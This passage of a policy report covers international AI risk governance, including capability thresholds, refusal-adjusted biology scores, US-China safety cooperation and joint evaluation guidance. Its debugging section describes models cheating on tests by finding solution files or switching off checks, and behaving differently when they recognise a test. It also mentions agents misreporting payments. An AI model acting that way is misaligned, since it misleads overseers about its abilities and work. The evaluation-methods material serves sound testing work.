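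Neither definition gives a number. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, objects that the High threshold could mean enabling 0.01 per cent of novices or all of them. If a later model raised the completion rate in the laboratory trial from 6.6 to 13 per cent, success would double, but seven in eight novices would still fail. Two reasonable assessors could then disagree about whether the model provides "meaningful" help.

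Definitions also change. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. The May version reworded the upper threshold, which had referred to help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the company regards this as a clarification, not a substantive change. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its framework by August. But Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) shows that the company was still applying the April 2025 version in October. Regulators comparing two reports have to check which wording each one used.

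The scores behind a classification need similar care, because refusals can make a model seem to know less than it does. On 30 October 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model for approved organisations. It has the same weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) as the company's main model, GPT-6 Astra, but refuses fewer questions. On a test of hazardous biological knowledge, GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4 per cent of questions and answered 78.3 per cent correctly, while Astra refused 29.2 per cent and answered 63.3 per cent correctly.

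OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer, because a model may know an answer it declines to give. GPT-Rosalind-6 scores 85.0 per cent on this measure. The company's guide value for High is 80 per cent, so whether the model passes depends on how the assessors treat refusals. After this adjustment the model exceeded the guide values on three of four tests, and OpenAI classified it as High. On the same day the company corrected one of Astra's biology scores from 61.6 to 59.2 per cent, because the outside testers had let Astra search the web but not the comparison models.

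Suppose one government reads that a model is rated High, and another reads that a different model has probably passed CB-1, which is how *CB Threat Models* summarises Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview. The governments cannot tell from the labels which model is more dangerous. To find out, they would need to know the definitions, the baselines, how refusals were treated and the state of the safeguards, and they would probably have to rerun some tests.

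### What governments could do together

The easiest improvement would be a shared report template with fields for the exact model version, whether its filters were on, which tools it could use, how the testers treated refusals, and which definition the company applied, with its date. None of this reveals how to make a weapon. Companies might welcome a template, since they already write for several authorities at once. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework to explain how its practices fit both the EU code and California's law on frontier AI.

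Governments could also ask for some information before a model is finished. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) suggests that companies report the expected dates and computing power of a training run, whether the data include biological sequences, and whether they expect the model to approach a threshold. It also lists the location of the computing cluster, which a home government might need but would be unlikely to share with other states. An international template should therefore be shorter than a national one.

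Common threshold definitions would be harder to agree on, but governments could start with the parts that cause the most confusion. They could set the year for comparison, describe the typical novice, say whether spreading an agent is part of the task, and decide how large an increase in success counts as meaningful. They could draw on elements of the trial, such as its limits on prior experience and time and its measurable criteria for each task. Governments would have to review the definitions as models improve, and they would need cheaper tests for the months between trials.

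Governments need to exchange classified information to assess weapons risks. The US taskforce formed in November 2024 can combine such information with model tests because it includes the Departments of Defense and Energy and the National Institutes of Health, but it is a national body. Companies' published frameworks are of limited use for assessing these risks. OpenAI does not treat nuclear and radiological capability as a fully tracked category, and plans to consult the US government about it, partly because the relevant information is classified.

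Close allies could begin by sharing their verdicts on a model and how confident they are in them. Because partners cannot check a verdict alone, the allies could then describe how they tested the model, and share the test questions and answers only with the few partners that have suitable security arrangements.

Mutual recognition would have to wait until most of this is in place. The OECD warns readers of the Hiroshima reports that taking part does not amount to compliance or equivalence with other frameworks. A more realistic step is for governments to accept each other's evidence but make their own decisions. Canada, for example, could accept Singapore's record of what a model did under agreed conditions, then decide whether Canadians may use it.

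### The case against common thresholds

Countries differ in law and in how much risk they will accept. A state with a strong public health service may tolerate a model that would worry a poorer neighbour, and a state that hopes for new medicines may accept more danger to get them. The Network's members protected these differences when they reserved flexibility. Governments might also agree on a threshold only as strict as the most permissive of them would accept, and companies would then treat it as permission to go that far.

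The other objection is that the science is not ready. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in much detail, ahead of time, which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It therefore recommends that developers make a strong overall case for safety, but admits that parties may have very different ideas of a good assessment. Hong and colleagues note that there is no consensus on what counts as meaningful help to a novice. A numerical threshold set by treaty in 2025, based on what novices could do with that summer's models, might already be useless.

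The usual reply is that governments can agree on standards of evidence without agreeing on how much risk to tolerate. Anthropic wants countries to harmonise their standards of evidence "to avoid a race to the bottom". OpenAI called in September 2026 for international standards with shared definitions of high-quality evidence, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. Both companies would save money by satisfying one standard instead of many, so their support does not prove the idea is good. But the confusion over baselines and refusals is real, and clearing it up does not require any government to accept more risk.

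Anthropic's change of policy also weakens the argument for letting companies set thresholds. It had previously committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. It now says it cannot follow its industry-wide recommendations alone, because the least careful developers would set the pace if the others stopped. This gives governments a reason to act together, since neither a single company nor a single country whose companies have foreign rivals can solve the problem alone.

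I would not extend the freedom to differ to the very worst cases.

 

Countries can reasonably tolerate different levels of risk where each mostly bears the consequences of its own choice. But a state that bans a model gains little protection from a pandemic if someone uses the model abroad to start one. The companies' upper thresholds for this risk are also more similar than their wording suggests. OpenAI's refers to an agent that could kill millions of people, and Anthropic's to one with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. Governments could leave the lower threshold to national choice and seek a common minimum only for models that could help cause harm on that scale. The idea of convening states when a model crosses a threshold, which came up later in 2026, also depends on a common threshold of this kind.

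## 2025: which areas researchers thought rival states could share

A common minimum for the worst risks would do little unless both the United States and China accepted it. They are the two leading AI powers and rivals, so each worries about what it might give away by cooperating. In April 2025, Bucknall and colleagues compared how much a government would risk by sharing work with a rival in four areas of technical safety research.

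| | Advances dangerous AI everywhere | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes secrets | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

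The researchers judged verification and protocols easier to share than infrastructure and evaluations, though they did not advise governments to avoid the harder two. None of the ratings is worse than moderate, but they are judgements, not measurements. None of the 22 researchers gave a Chinese affiliation, and a Chinese official might see more danger than they did in showing foreigners a data centre.

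The researchers also left the benefits of cooperation to later work. Their table therefore shows which areas carry the least risk for a government, and these may not be the areas where cooperation would benefit it most.

### Why some areas are safer

Verification here means checking a claim about an AI system or the hardware behind it. A method for confirming a company's claim about how much computing power it used to train a model does not improve the model, and both sides can agree beforehand which claims they will check. States may also trust a checking tool more if they helped to build it. Rivals could also work on audits whose results outsiders can confirm, or on marks that identify AI-generated content. Formal proofs that a model meets its specification are much further off, because current methods cannot handle language models.

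Protocols are written procedures, such as criteria for judging companies' safety frameworks, a common definition of an AI incident, or standards for protecting a model's weights from theft. They have the lowest risk ratings because they mostly organize existing knowledge. The main danger is that a state could win international approval for its own standard and impose it on foreign companies at home, because World Trade Organization rules require countries to use international standards in place of domestic ones. Bucknall and colleagues report that Chinese actors have done this with standards from the International Telecommunication Union, but regard such misuse as the exception.

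Infrastructure covers the computers and software that researchers use for safety work. Someone could use a shared computing cluster to train a dangerous model, or hide a backdoor in it, although each partner could also more easily notice what the other was doing there. The ratings fit clusters better than software, because Inspect and Moonshot, the British and Singaporean testing tools that the Network used in its pilot, probably reveal nothing sensitive about national systems. Other work supports the caution about clusters. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) describes how sharing computing resources has become highly politicised, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* considers it unlikely that a US-led project to build frontier models would admit adversaries.

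With evaluations, the test itself can be as sensitive as the result.

### What would change hands

Suppose two states agree to declare every large training run, and one declares a run of 10²⁵ operations. To check this, the other needs to know how many chips the developer used, how fast they are, how busy they were and how long they ran, but it does not need the model, the training data or the code. If 10,000 chips can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and were busy 40 per cent of the time for 30 days, the total is about 10²⁵, which matches the declaration. If an inspector counts 20,000 such chips, the state has to explain what the other half were doing.

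An inspector inside a data centre may still learn more than the agreement intended, such as the hardware's weaknesses or the type of security system. Developing the method together can also expose secrets, because engineers who design a checking device for a chip may need to know how the chip works. Some proposed devices avoid this by working independently of the chip's design. A partner could also hide a flaw in the tool and later exploit it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

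If the same two states tested whether a model could attack an electricity grid, they would reveal the grid's weak points and exchange elicitation methods, which can also improve a model's ordinary performance. For instance, asking a model to "think step by step" began as a simple way to get better answers and later became part of some reasoning models' standing instructions. A state given access to the other's model might also try to tamper with it.

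Researchers have built early versions of secure test environments that keep the test data private. These could protect the details of the grid, but a partner would still learn from the scores how close a model is to a dangerous ability. How much a test reveals depends more on its subject than on the label "evaluation". For example, a detailed protocol for biological weapons tests could reveal more than a joint test for bias.

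### How other experts set priorities

More than 100 participants from 11 countries met in Singapore on 26 April 2025 to discuss the draft of *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. They included researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, as well as staff of the British, Japanese and Korean institutes, all contributing as individuals. An eight-member committee had written the draft from the *International AI Safety Report* and existing research agendas, and revised it after several rounds of comments. The final version therefore records points of broad agreement, and it does not rank them.

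The participants divided safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. They identified some verification methods, risk-management standards and risk evaluations as "areas of mutual interest", meaning work that developers would gain from sharing even with competitors. Examples included carefully defined risk thresholds and warnings about dangerous systems. If a country discovers that a new system could help criminals worldwide, it has reason to tell others so that they can reduce the risk. The participants were more cautious about sharing methods that draw out stronger dangerous abilities.

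This is close to what Bucknall and colleagues concluded, but it is not independent confirmation, because the Singapore text cites their paper on this point and several of them, including Yoshua Bengio, took part in the conference.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are smaller meetings of senior Chinese and Western scientists, who draft and sign a joint statement at each one. Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin started them in October 2023. Participants at the first meeting warned of both misuse and loss of control, and called for an international process to coordinate work on advanced AI, according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) reports that participants at the March 2024 meeting in Beijing called for limits that developers should not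 cross.

In September 2024, the scientists meeting in Venice asked states to prepare for emergencies, set up a framework for assuring safety, and support independent research on verification (IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, 2024). Bucknall's group cited the Venice meeting when choosing verification as an area to study, so Chinese scientists had at least some influence on the list. Participants at the Shanghai meeting in July 2025 urged governments and researchers to keep AI systems under human control (Yicai Global's *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*).

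For *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 researchers to rate 105 technical areas between December 2024 and March 2025, and 53 responded. Respondents scored only the areas they knew, from 1 to 5, on importance and tractability. An area scored high on importance if solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or causing over $10 billion in damage. It scored high on tractability if $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. The survey ranked areas by multiplying the two averages.

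Forecasting how new abilities emerge as models grow ranked first, followed by evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, tests for deception and persuasion, monitoring of AI agents, and cyber evaluations. The exact order means little because only three people rated the importance of the top area. All three gave it a 5, and if one had given it a 3, it would have fallen to sixth place. The finding that tests and monitoring generally did well is better supported. O'Brien and colleagues note that a 2023 survey by Schuett and others also found tests for dangerous abilities to be among the most promising areas.

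Only one respondent named government as their main affiliation, and governments may have other priorities. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first in a United Nations consultation with over 1,500 submissions, while most other groups put safety first.

### Important areas that rivals cannot easily share

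The last column of this table applies the reasoning of Bucknall and colleagues to six areas that survey respondents considered important. The survey did not cover cooperation between states.

| Area | Importance | Tractability | Could rivals share it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new abilities | 5.00 | 4.25 | Hard: the results may also help developers build stronger models |
| CBRN evaluations | 4.67 | 4.33 | Hard: the tests can contain weapons knowledge |
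| Cyber evaluations | 4.50 | 4.25 | Hard: the tests can reveal weak points in national systems |
| Monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | Easier: partners can test the monitoring system without testing the model's own abilities |
| Evaluation methods and metrics | 4.14 | 4.20 | Easier: most of the work needs no dangerous material |
| Security of model weights | 4.50 | 3.25 | In part: general standards, but not the actual defences |

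The experts agree that governments need better ways to find out what AI systems can do. They also gave high scores to tests for weapons and hacking ability, which rivals would find especially hard to run together. Verification is relatively safe to share, but much of its value depends on an agreement that somebody wants to check, and the rivals may never make one.

Evaluation methods look like the best compromise. They were rated slightly less important, but by at least 14 people, and opinions differed less than on almost any other area. Two rivals could use questions on harmless subjects to work out how many times to repeat a test, or how to tell whether a model's training data included the answers. Each could then apply the methods to dangerous subjects on its own, but neither would know whether the other had done so.

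### Does cooperation help the rival or give it cover?

Some safety work has also made AI more capable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give answers like the ones those people preferred, which can make it both safer and more useful. Shared research can also strengthen a rival's industry. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in China in 1998. Its first head later founded a leading Chinese AI company, and in 2015 a team at the laboratory introduced deep residual networks, which greatly advanced the field.

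The Microsoft case is a reason for caution about joint work on AI in general, but less so about agreeing on what counts as an incident, because a shared definition does not improve anyone's model. Since 2017, American AI safety researchers have worked with colleagues in China more often than with those in any other foreign country, although most of the Americans' work has no foreign co-author. Avoiding all official cooperation would therefore leave much of this exchange in place, and governments would do better to restrict the few sensitive topics.

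The other objection is that a state may join safety talks to look responsible while changing nothing at home. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, and that compliance was patchy worldwide. Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought Beijing supported its new AI safety body, CnAISDA, mainly to gain a place in international discussions. It also saw obstacles on the American side, including an administration more interested in AI's opportunities than its dangers.

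MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects statements that suggest otherwise, such as Premier Li Qiang's call in July 2025 for a global governance framework "as soon as possible". These statements show that AI governance has support among China's top leaders, but a government that only wanted to appear cooperative would make them too. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses the Cold War to argue that rivals can cooperate substantially. It cites Bucknall's paper, whose Cold War examples include joint American and Soviet work on verifying nuclear tests.

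States can better address the worry that a partner will use cooperation as cover by choosing work that is useful even if the partner is insincere. For example, a published method for detecting faulty test results is useful even if one of its designers never applies it. Where a partner's promises do matter, states can start small. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes stages in which the United States and China first exchange information and open secure channels, then invest in prototype verification methods, and only later conclude a formal agreement. A state that used the early stages as cover would gain some goodwill but few secrets.

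### What changed in 2026

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) updated the list in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, after a second meeting in May with participants from 13 countries. They again described safety research as often an area of mutual interest, and wrote that agreeing on priorities and sharing much of what researchers learn often has "little to no competitive cost". They again cited Bucknall's paper for the idea of mutual interest, along with one other paper from 2025. More scientists have now endorsed the idea, but the update contains no new test of it.

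The update does add to the reasons for cooperating. Models that anyone can download are now an estimated 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, and users can remove their safeguards. Bengio and colleagues therefore consider the misuse of these models a problem that all countries share. The fifth IDAIS meeting, held in London in April, similarly warned that groups with little technical skill could gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year, and that biological misuse could follow soon after, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). If that is right, both governments face the same criminals, and a secret about how to get dangerous help from a model loses much of its value within months.

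Neither group explained how rivals could run cyber or biological tests together without exposing secrets. But the Singapore participants added a fourth area of research, societal resilience, which means preparing for failures and misuse. Some of this work can reduce the harm a model could do without requiring a government to reveal what its own models are capable of. For example, companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and software makers can fix security flaws faster.

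In February 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-governmental organisation, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association jointly called for coordinated, practical measures against emerging biological risks, though their statement was not specifically about AI (*NTI CACDA Joint Statement 2026*, 2026). A joint statement is far from a working arrangement between governments, but DNA screening would be a sensible subject for the United States and China to raise in their AI talks.

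## December 2025 to July 2026: agreeing how to measure AI systems

In December 2025 the Network's members met in San Diego, alongside the machine learning conference NeurIPS. They narrowed their joint work to the science of evaluation, removed the word "safety" from the Network's name, and made the United Kingdom its coordinator. They published a list of agreed principles and open questions in February 2026, and a best practice document for testers in July.

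### Why "safety" went

The members' stated reason was that the science of measurement has to keep pace with the technology. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* links good measurement to public trust, and trust to wider use of AI and new jobs. A year earlier, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes had instead emphasised in its mission statement helping governments understand the risks of advanced AI and suggesting ways to minimise harm.

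Critics can read the change as a result of American pressure or as a retreat from the study of risk. Some of the background to the first reading is documented. The Trump administration renamed the American institute CAISI in 2025, and a NIST consortium of companies and universities dropped "safety" from its name in 2026. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* treats both as part of the same shift. CAISI also hosted the San Diego meeting. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), CAISI takes part in the Network to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

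American pressure is a plausible inference, but nobody has documented it. Neither government's announcement mentions an American demand. *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) reported the change from a draft document that referred only to a "re-focus". The British may also have needed little persuading, since their own institute had replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February 2025 (UK AISI, *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*).

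The evidence for a retreat from risk is mixed. Canada's and Singapore's institutes kept "safety" in their names, and the home page *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* still lists guidance on the risks of advanced systems among the institute's tasks. Even the renamed American consortium has one group on risks and another on chemical and biological security. But the members' joint programme has narrowed. Their guidance of July 2026 leaves out several kinds of test that matter most for grave dangers, including attacks on a model's safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a novice, and tests of what a model tends to do when nobody asks it for harm. The members say they may cover these later.

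### What the members agreed on in February

UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight points of agreement, most of which any careful experimenter would accept. Testers should state their aim before they start, describe their methods so others can repeat the work, check transcripts for faults, and give a margin of error. They should report each evaluation separately and write the main findings so non-specialists can follow them. The set-up should match the purpose, whether that is to measure a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use. Testers should also consider several languages and cultures.

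None of this is scientifically new, but the institutes had not always done it in their own joint exercises, where most results on fraud and data leakage were based on a single run.

The members could not agree on whether a test should start from a risk model, which describes a pathway to harm, such as the one assessors map for biological weapons. Supporters thought this ties a score to a concrete danger. Others pointed out that testers often have no particular harm in mind, as when they run a public benchmark to compare models. This is a large question for a group founded to study risk to leave open, and it supports the suspicion of a retreat better than the group's change of name does.

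The members also left open how flexible a report template should be, how to test whole systems, what to disclose, and what to prioritize when money and time are short. Three institutes addressed the last three questions in their own papers.

### From an aim to a score

*Best Practice*, by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers automated evaluations, in which a program or another AI model grades the answers. The network's members wrote it for third-party evaluators, meaning testers other than the developer, who mostly use existing tests. It does not explain how to build a new test or interpret a result.

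A tester first decides what the evaluation is for, such as comparing two models or assessing the risk that criminals will use a model for cyberattacks. The tester then defines what to measure, such as "the ability to answer graduate-level science questions" rather than "scientific ability", which is too vague to limit what anyone can claim from the score. If the questions are in Korean, a poor result could come from weak science or weak Korean, so the tester needs to measure the two separately.

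The next step is to look through the published benchmarks and read some of the questions by hand. A benchmark is of little use if nearly every model gets top marks, or if the questions have been online long enough for developers to have trained on them. The members warn that automation can lead testers to favour abilities that a machine can grade easily, which may not be the ones they care about. Where an AI model does the grading, people should check a representative sample of its grades. The joint language test had already shown the need for this.

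To make results comparable, the members distinguish between how a model produces its answers and how testers grade them. Testers should always grade every model the same way, but they can vary the prompts and settings, because a prompt that suits one model may hold another back. They should keep the prompt fixed to find out which model performs best with it, but adapt it to each model to measure that model's full ability.

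Testers are most likely to mislead themselves during that adaptation. Suppose a model's true success rate is 70 per cent, and a tester tries 20 equally good prompts on the same 100 questions. If chance affects each score independently, the highest score will average about 78 per cent. A tester who reports that figure attributes to the prompt about 8 percentage points that came from chance.

To address this, the members propose splitting the questions into three separate sets. The tester explores with two to five questions, tunes the prompts and settings on 70 to 80 per cent, and looks at the remaining 20 to 30 per cent only for the final score. These percentages are a rule of thumb, since a very large benchmark can use a smaller share for tuning. The tester also records each change, the reason for it and its effect, including the versions that did not work.

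Testers should start with small runs to catch mistakes before they use much computing power. They should keep full logs of the model's answers and the grader's verdicts, and record the model version, the exact code version and all the settings. They should also label each log as coming from a trial or the final run, so that colleagues who open the files a year later can tell which results count.

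Debugging means reading those logs for results that are wrong for reasons unrelated to ability:

- The model may have cheated, by searching for the answers online, finding a solution file or switching off a check that its program would fail.
- It may have recognised the test and behaved differently. Testers should report any sign of this, but a model that gives no sign may still have noticed.
- The company hosting the model may have rounded its weights to save memory, or made a mistake in the configuration, so that the model performs worse than it should. A comparison with the developer's published scores can reveal this.

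### How much of this is American?

The members built their guidance on NIST AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark tests that CAISI had released for public comment shortly before the February statement. They took three design principles from it (comparability, realistic conditions and control of costs) and referred readers to it for detail on almost every step. They added more specific advice for outside testers, especially on elicitation, which the American draft calls "performance optimisation".

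American influence on the content is therefore well documented, unlike American influence on the name. NIST also claims that the February consensus reflects many of CAISI's efforts. But the members also used other countries' work. The three-way split follows a British procedure for elicitation, and several passages refer to Singapore's *Starter Kit* for testing applications. The result is better described as a joint supplement to an American draft. If NIST changes the draft after the public comments, the members may have to revise their own text.

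### One model, two scores

In an invented example, two institutes test the same downloadable model on a science benchmark of 800 questions. Institute B uses 5 questions for exploration and 595 for tuning, and both institutes take their final scores from the other 200. Institute A reports 62 per cent and Institute B reports 84. Under the guidance, each would also have to report at least the following.

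| | Institute A | Institute B |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | What an ordinary user gets | What a determined user could get |
| Where the model runs | The developer's own service | The institute's computers |
| Safeguards | On | Off |
| Reasoning effort | Low | High |
| Temperature | 0 | 1 |
| Attempts per question | One | Five |
| A question counts as solved if | The only attempt is right | At least one attempt is right |
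| Grader | A fixed rule | An AI model, with a human check on a sample |

They would add the prompts, the version of the model and the code, the margins of error, and whatever Institute B changed during tuning.

The counting rule explains most of the gap. Institute B's logs show that, of 200 questions, the model solved 120 in all five attempts, 32 in none, and the other 48 in two attempts out of five on average. Counting a question as solved if at least one attempt succeeded gives 168 questions, or 84 per cent. The average over all 1,000 attempts is about 70 per cent, which is the fairer comparison with Institute A's single attempt.

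The institutes then run both sets of answers through the same grader. They find that Institute A's rule had rejected six correct answers because the model wrote "one half" where the rule expected "0.5". Institute A's score rises to 65 per cent and Institute B's does not change, which reduces the gap between them from 22 points to about 5.

Chance is unlikely to explain all of that difference. If the model behaved for Institute A as it did for Institute B, a second run by A would usually score within about 3 points of its first. The rest probably comes from the safeguards, the reasoning effort or the way each institute ran the model. Institute A could find out by changing one of these at a time. It might also decide that this is unnecessary, because the two institutes were asking different questions and both answers can be right, which the scores of 62 and 84 alone would not show.

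### Testing whole systems

The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) explains how the risks change when a model becomes part of a product. A general chatbot may invent a historical fact, while a customer service chatbot may invent a refund policy. An agent that can make payments may refund the wrong person or report a payment it hasn't made.

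Singapore's answer is to copy real use as closely as possible. Testers should reach the system the way its users do, with the same filters, tools and memory of earlier conversations, but the system should be disconnected from live services so that a test cannot, for example, issue a real refund. The test material should also resemble the real work, so a product that writes medical notes should be tested on conversations between doctors and patients rather than multiple-choice questions.

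Scoring has to cover how an agent completes a task as well as the result. If the agent must follow a fixed procedure, testers can check whether it took the steps in the right order. If it can choose its own method, it may succeed in a way nobody expected, so it makes more sense to check the result, such as whether a file now contains the right entry. Testers should also compare the agent's actions with its own report of them.

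There is no universal pass mark for such systems. The institute suggests naming failures that are unacceptable however well the system does otherwise, then fixing and retesting the system until they disappear. For everything else, testers can compare the system with its previous version, similar products or people who do the same job.

This realism makes the Network's main purpose, comparing results, harder to achieve. A test built around one hospital's software is of little use for judging another's. The institute acknowledges the problem and calls for shared reporting standards, but does not yet propose any.

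### What to disclose and what to hold back

Institutes have faced the question of what to tell one another since the Network began. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) argued that the British and American institutes should share some categories of information with the other members, withhold others, and decide the rest case by case. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* extends the question to all testers and favours openness by default. It recommends that they disclose the purpose, the method, the exact model and settings, the limits of the result, and any ties to the company whose model they tested.

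Almost every score should come with a confidence interval. In the Canadian example, a model gets 83 of 100 questions right, but its score on a different set of similar questions could plausibly be anywhere from 74 to 89 per cent. A second model that gets 87 right has a range of about 79 to 92 per cent, so it may not be better. If testers gave each model a separate set of questions, they would need about 1,250 questions per model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 4 points at this level.

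The Canadians would withhold three kinds of material from the public: questions that contain dangerous knowledge, methods that defeat a model's safeguards, and part of any test set that developers might train on. A developer may need the full details of a jailbreak to repair its model, and trusted governments, including the Network's members, could receive them securely. The public would get a general description, and perhaps harmless sample questions.

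The hardest conflict is over whether to publish test questions. Other scientists need the questions to repeat a test exactly, but once they are public, developers can train on them or generate similar ones. The Canadians conclude that only withholding a large proportion of the questions would greatly reduce this risk, but they don't specify how much. Institutes could hold the secret portion, a useful job that companies cannot credibly do for themselves.

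The Canadians want templates to allow some flexibility, because rigid rules could encourage developers to game them. That is reasonable, but a template could still require a few fields. In the hypothetical case above, stating the number of attempts and the counting rule would have cleared up most of the confusion.

### What to do with little money

According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the French institute, INESIA, advises testers to start by asking who will make the decision that depends on the result and which findings would change the next step. INESIA then recommends running light tests, going deeper only where they find a signal, and stating the limitations in the report.

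Suppose a ministry has to choose between two chatbots for tax questions and will reject any that reveals another citizen's data. A few dozen attempts to extract such data are then more useful than a long general knowledge test, because one clear leak is enough to rule a chatbot out.

The advice works less well when the first test finds nothing. A weak model and a badly prompted strong one can produce the same low score, and proper elicitation is one of the expensive parts of testing. For severe risks, a small institute should treat a negative result from a light test as a reason to ask a better-equipped partner for help, not as reassurance. The members' July guidance also leaves open which steps a tester with little money should take first.

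### A shared method without shared access

All of this assumes that the tester has access to the model. In September 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until American authorities had reviewed them, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The United Kingdom then coordinated the Network and had the best-funded institute of its kind.

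Britain announced in October that it had regained early access. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* quotes the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who was confident about the latest models but said that a country reliant on foreign technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Most other members have less bargaining power than Britain.

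A common method is still useful to institutes without early access to models. They can apply it to models that are on sale or free to download, and it helps them read other institutes' reports critically. Kenya, for instance, could see from a British report whether the safeguards were on and how many attempts the model had. But Kenya could not repeat the test before release, so an error like Singapore's in the pilot exercise could go unnoticed.

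No one has to act on the results, and each government still decides for itself how much risk to accept. *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) compares AI policy to regulating road safety without agreed speed limits, crash tests or even a definition of a car. The members have written part of a manual for testing AI systems, but they have not tried to set shared limits on risk. The manual does not yet cover AI agents in any depth, though the members have said they will give agents particular attention next.

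The method is most likely to have consequences in Europe, where companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code for general-purpose models must show that their evaluations are valid and reproducible. Unlike most of the institutes, the EU AI Office has legal powers. It could ask these companies for the settings, logs and margins of error that the Network's members, including the Office, have agreed a good test should produce.

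## 2026: what countries without leading AI developers ask for

A manual for testing AI systems helps only governments that have people to do the testing. In July 2026, a UN scientific panel found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models (Onmanorama, 2026). Most countries also import the technology. In 2025, American institutions produced 59 notable AI models, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13, according to The Indian Express's *Why the UN’s first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*.

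Governments outside these two countries mostly want tests in their own languages and settings, evaluators they can trust, computing power and training, and a say in the rules. They could press for these at four gatherings in 2026.

| | Who took part | What came out of it | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| India AI Impact Summit, February | 88 countries and organisations endorsed the declaration | Seven principles and a voluntary platform for testing tools | Over $250 billion in investment pledges for infrastructure |
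| UN Global Dialogue, Geneva, July | 163 countries, by the co-chairs' count | A summary by the co-chairs | None reported |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, Shanghai, July | 29 founding countries, later 38 | A treaty organisation | No budget reported |
| Bridgetown summit, November | Governments, companies, scientists and civil society | A call for talks on a risk management framework | $3 billion target, no donors named |

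### New Delhi: a promise to test in more languages

Only one of the seven principles in India's declaration, the trustworthiness of AI systems, is mainly about safety. The others concern skills, wider access, energy use, science, the sharing of AI resources, and growth. Business Standard's *AI Summit declaration urges democratising resources and trusted AI systems* reports that the endorsers also called for a Trusted AI Commons, a platform with tools, benchmarks and good practice that any country could adapt. The platform could save a small country a lot of work, but the country would still need people to adapt the tools and run them.

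The summit also produced the New Delhi Frontier Model Voluntary Commitments, which ask companies to evaluate their models in several languages. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) welcome this in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, but warn that it could become a box-checking exercise. A company could meet the commitment with a test that reveals little, because many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one benchmark and few benchmarks test a model in the setting where people will use it.

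António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked at the summit for a global fund for skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries. His target was $3 billion, which he said was less than 1 per cent of one technology company's annual revenue (United Nations' *Secretary-General, at AI Impact Summit, Urges $3 Billion in Investment*). It is also a little over 1 per cent of the infrastructure investment pledged in New Delhi.

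### Geneva: a scientific panel and a dialogue

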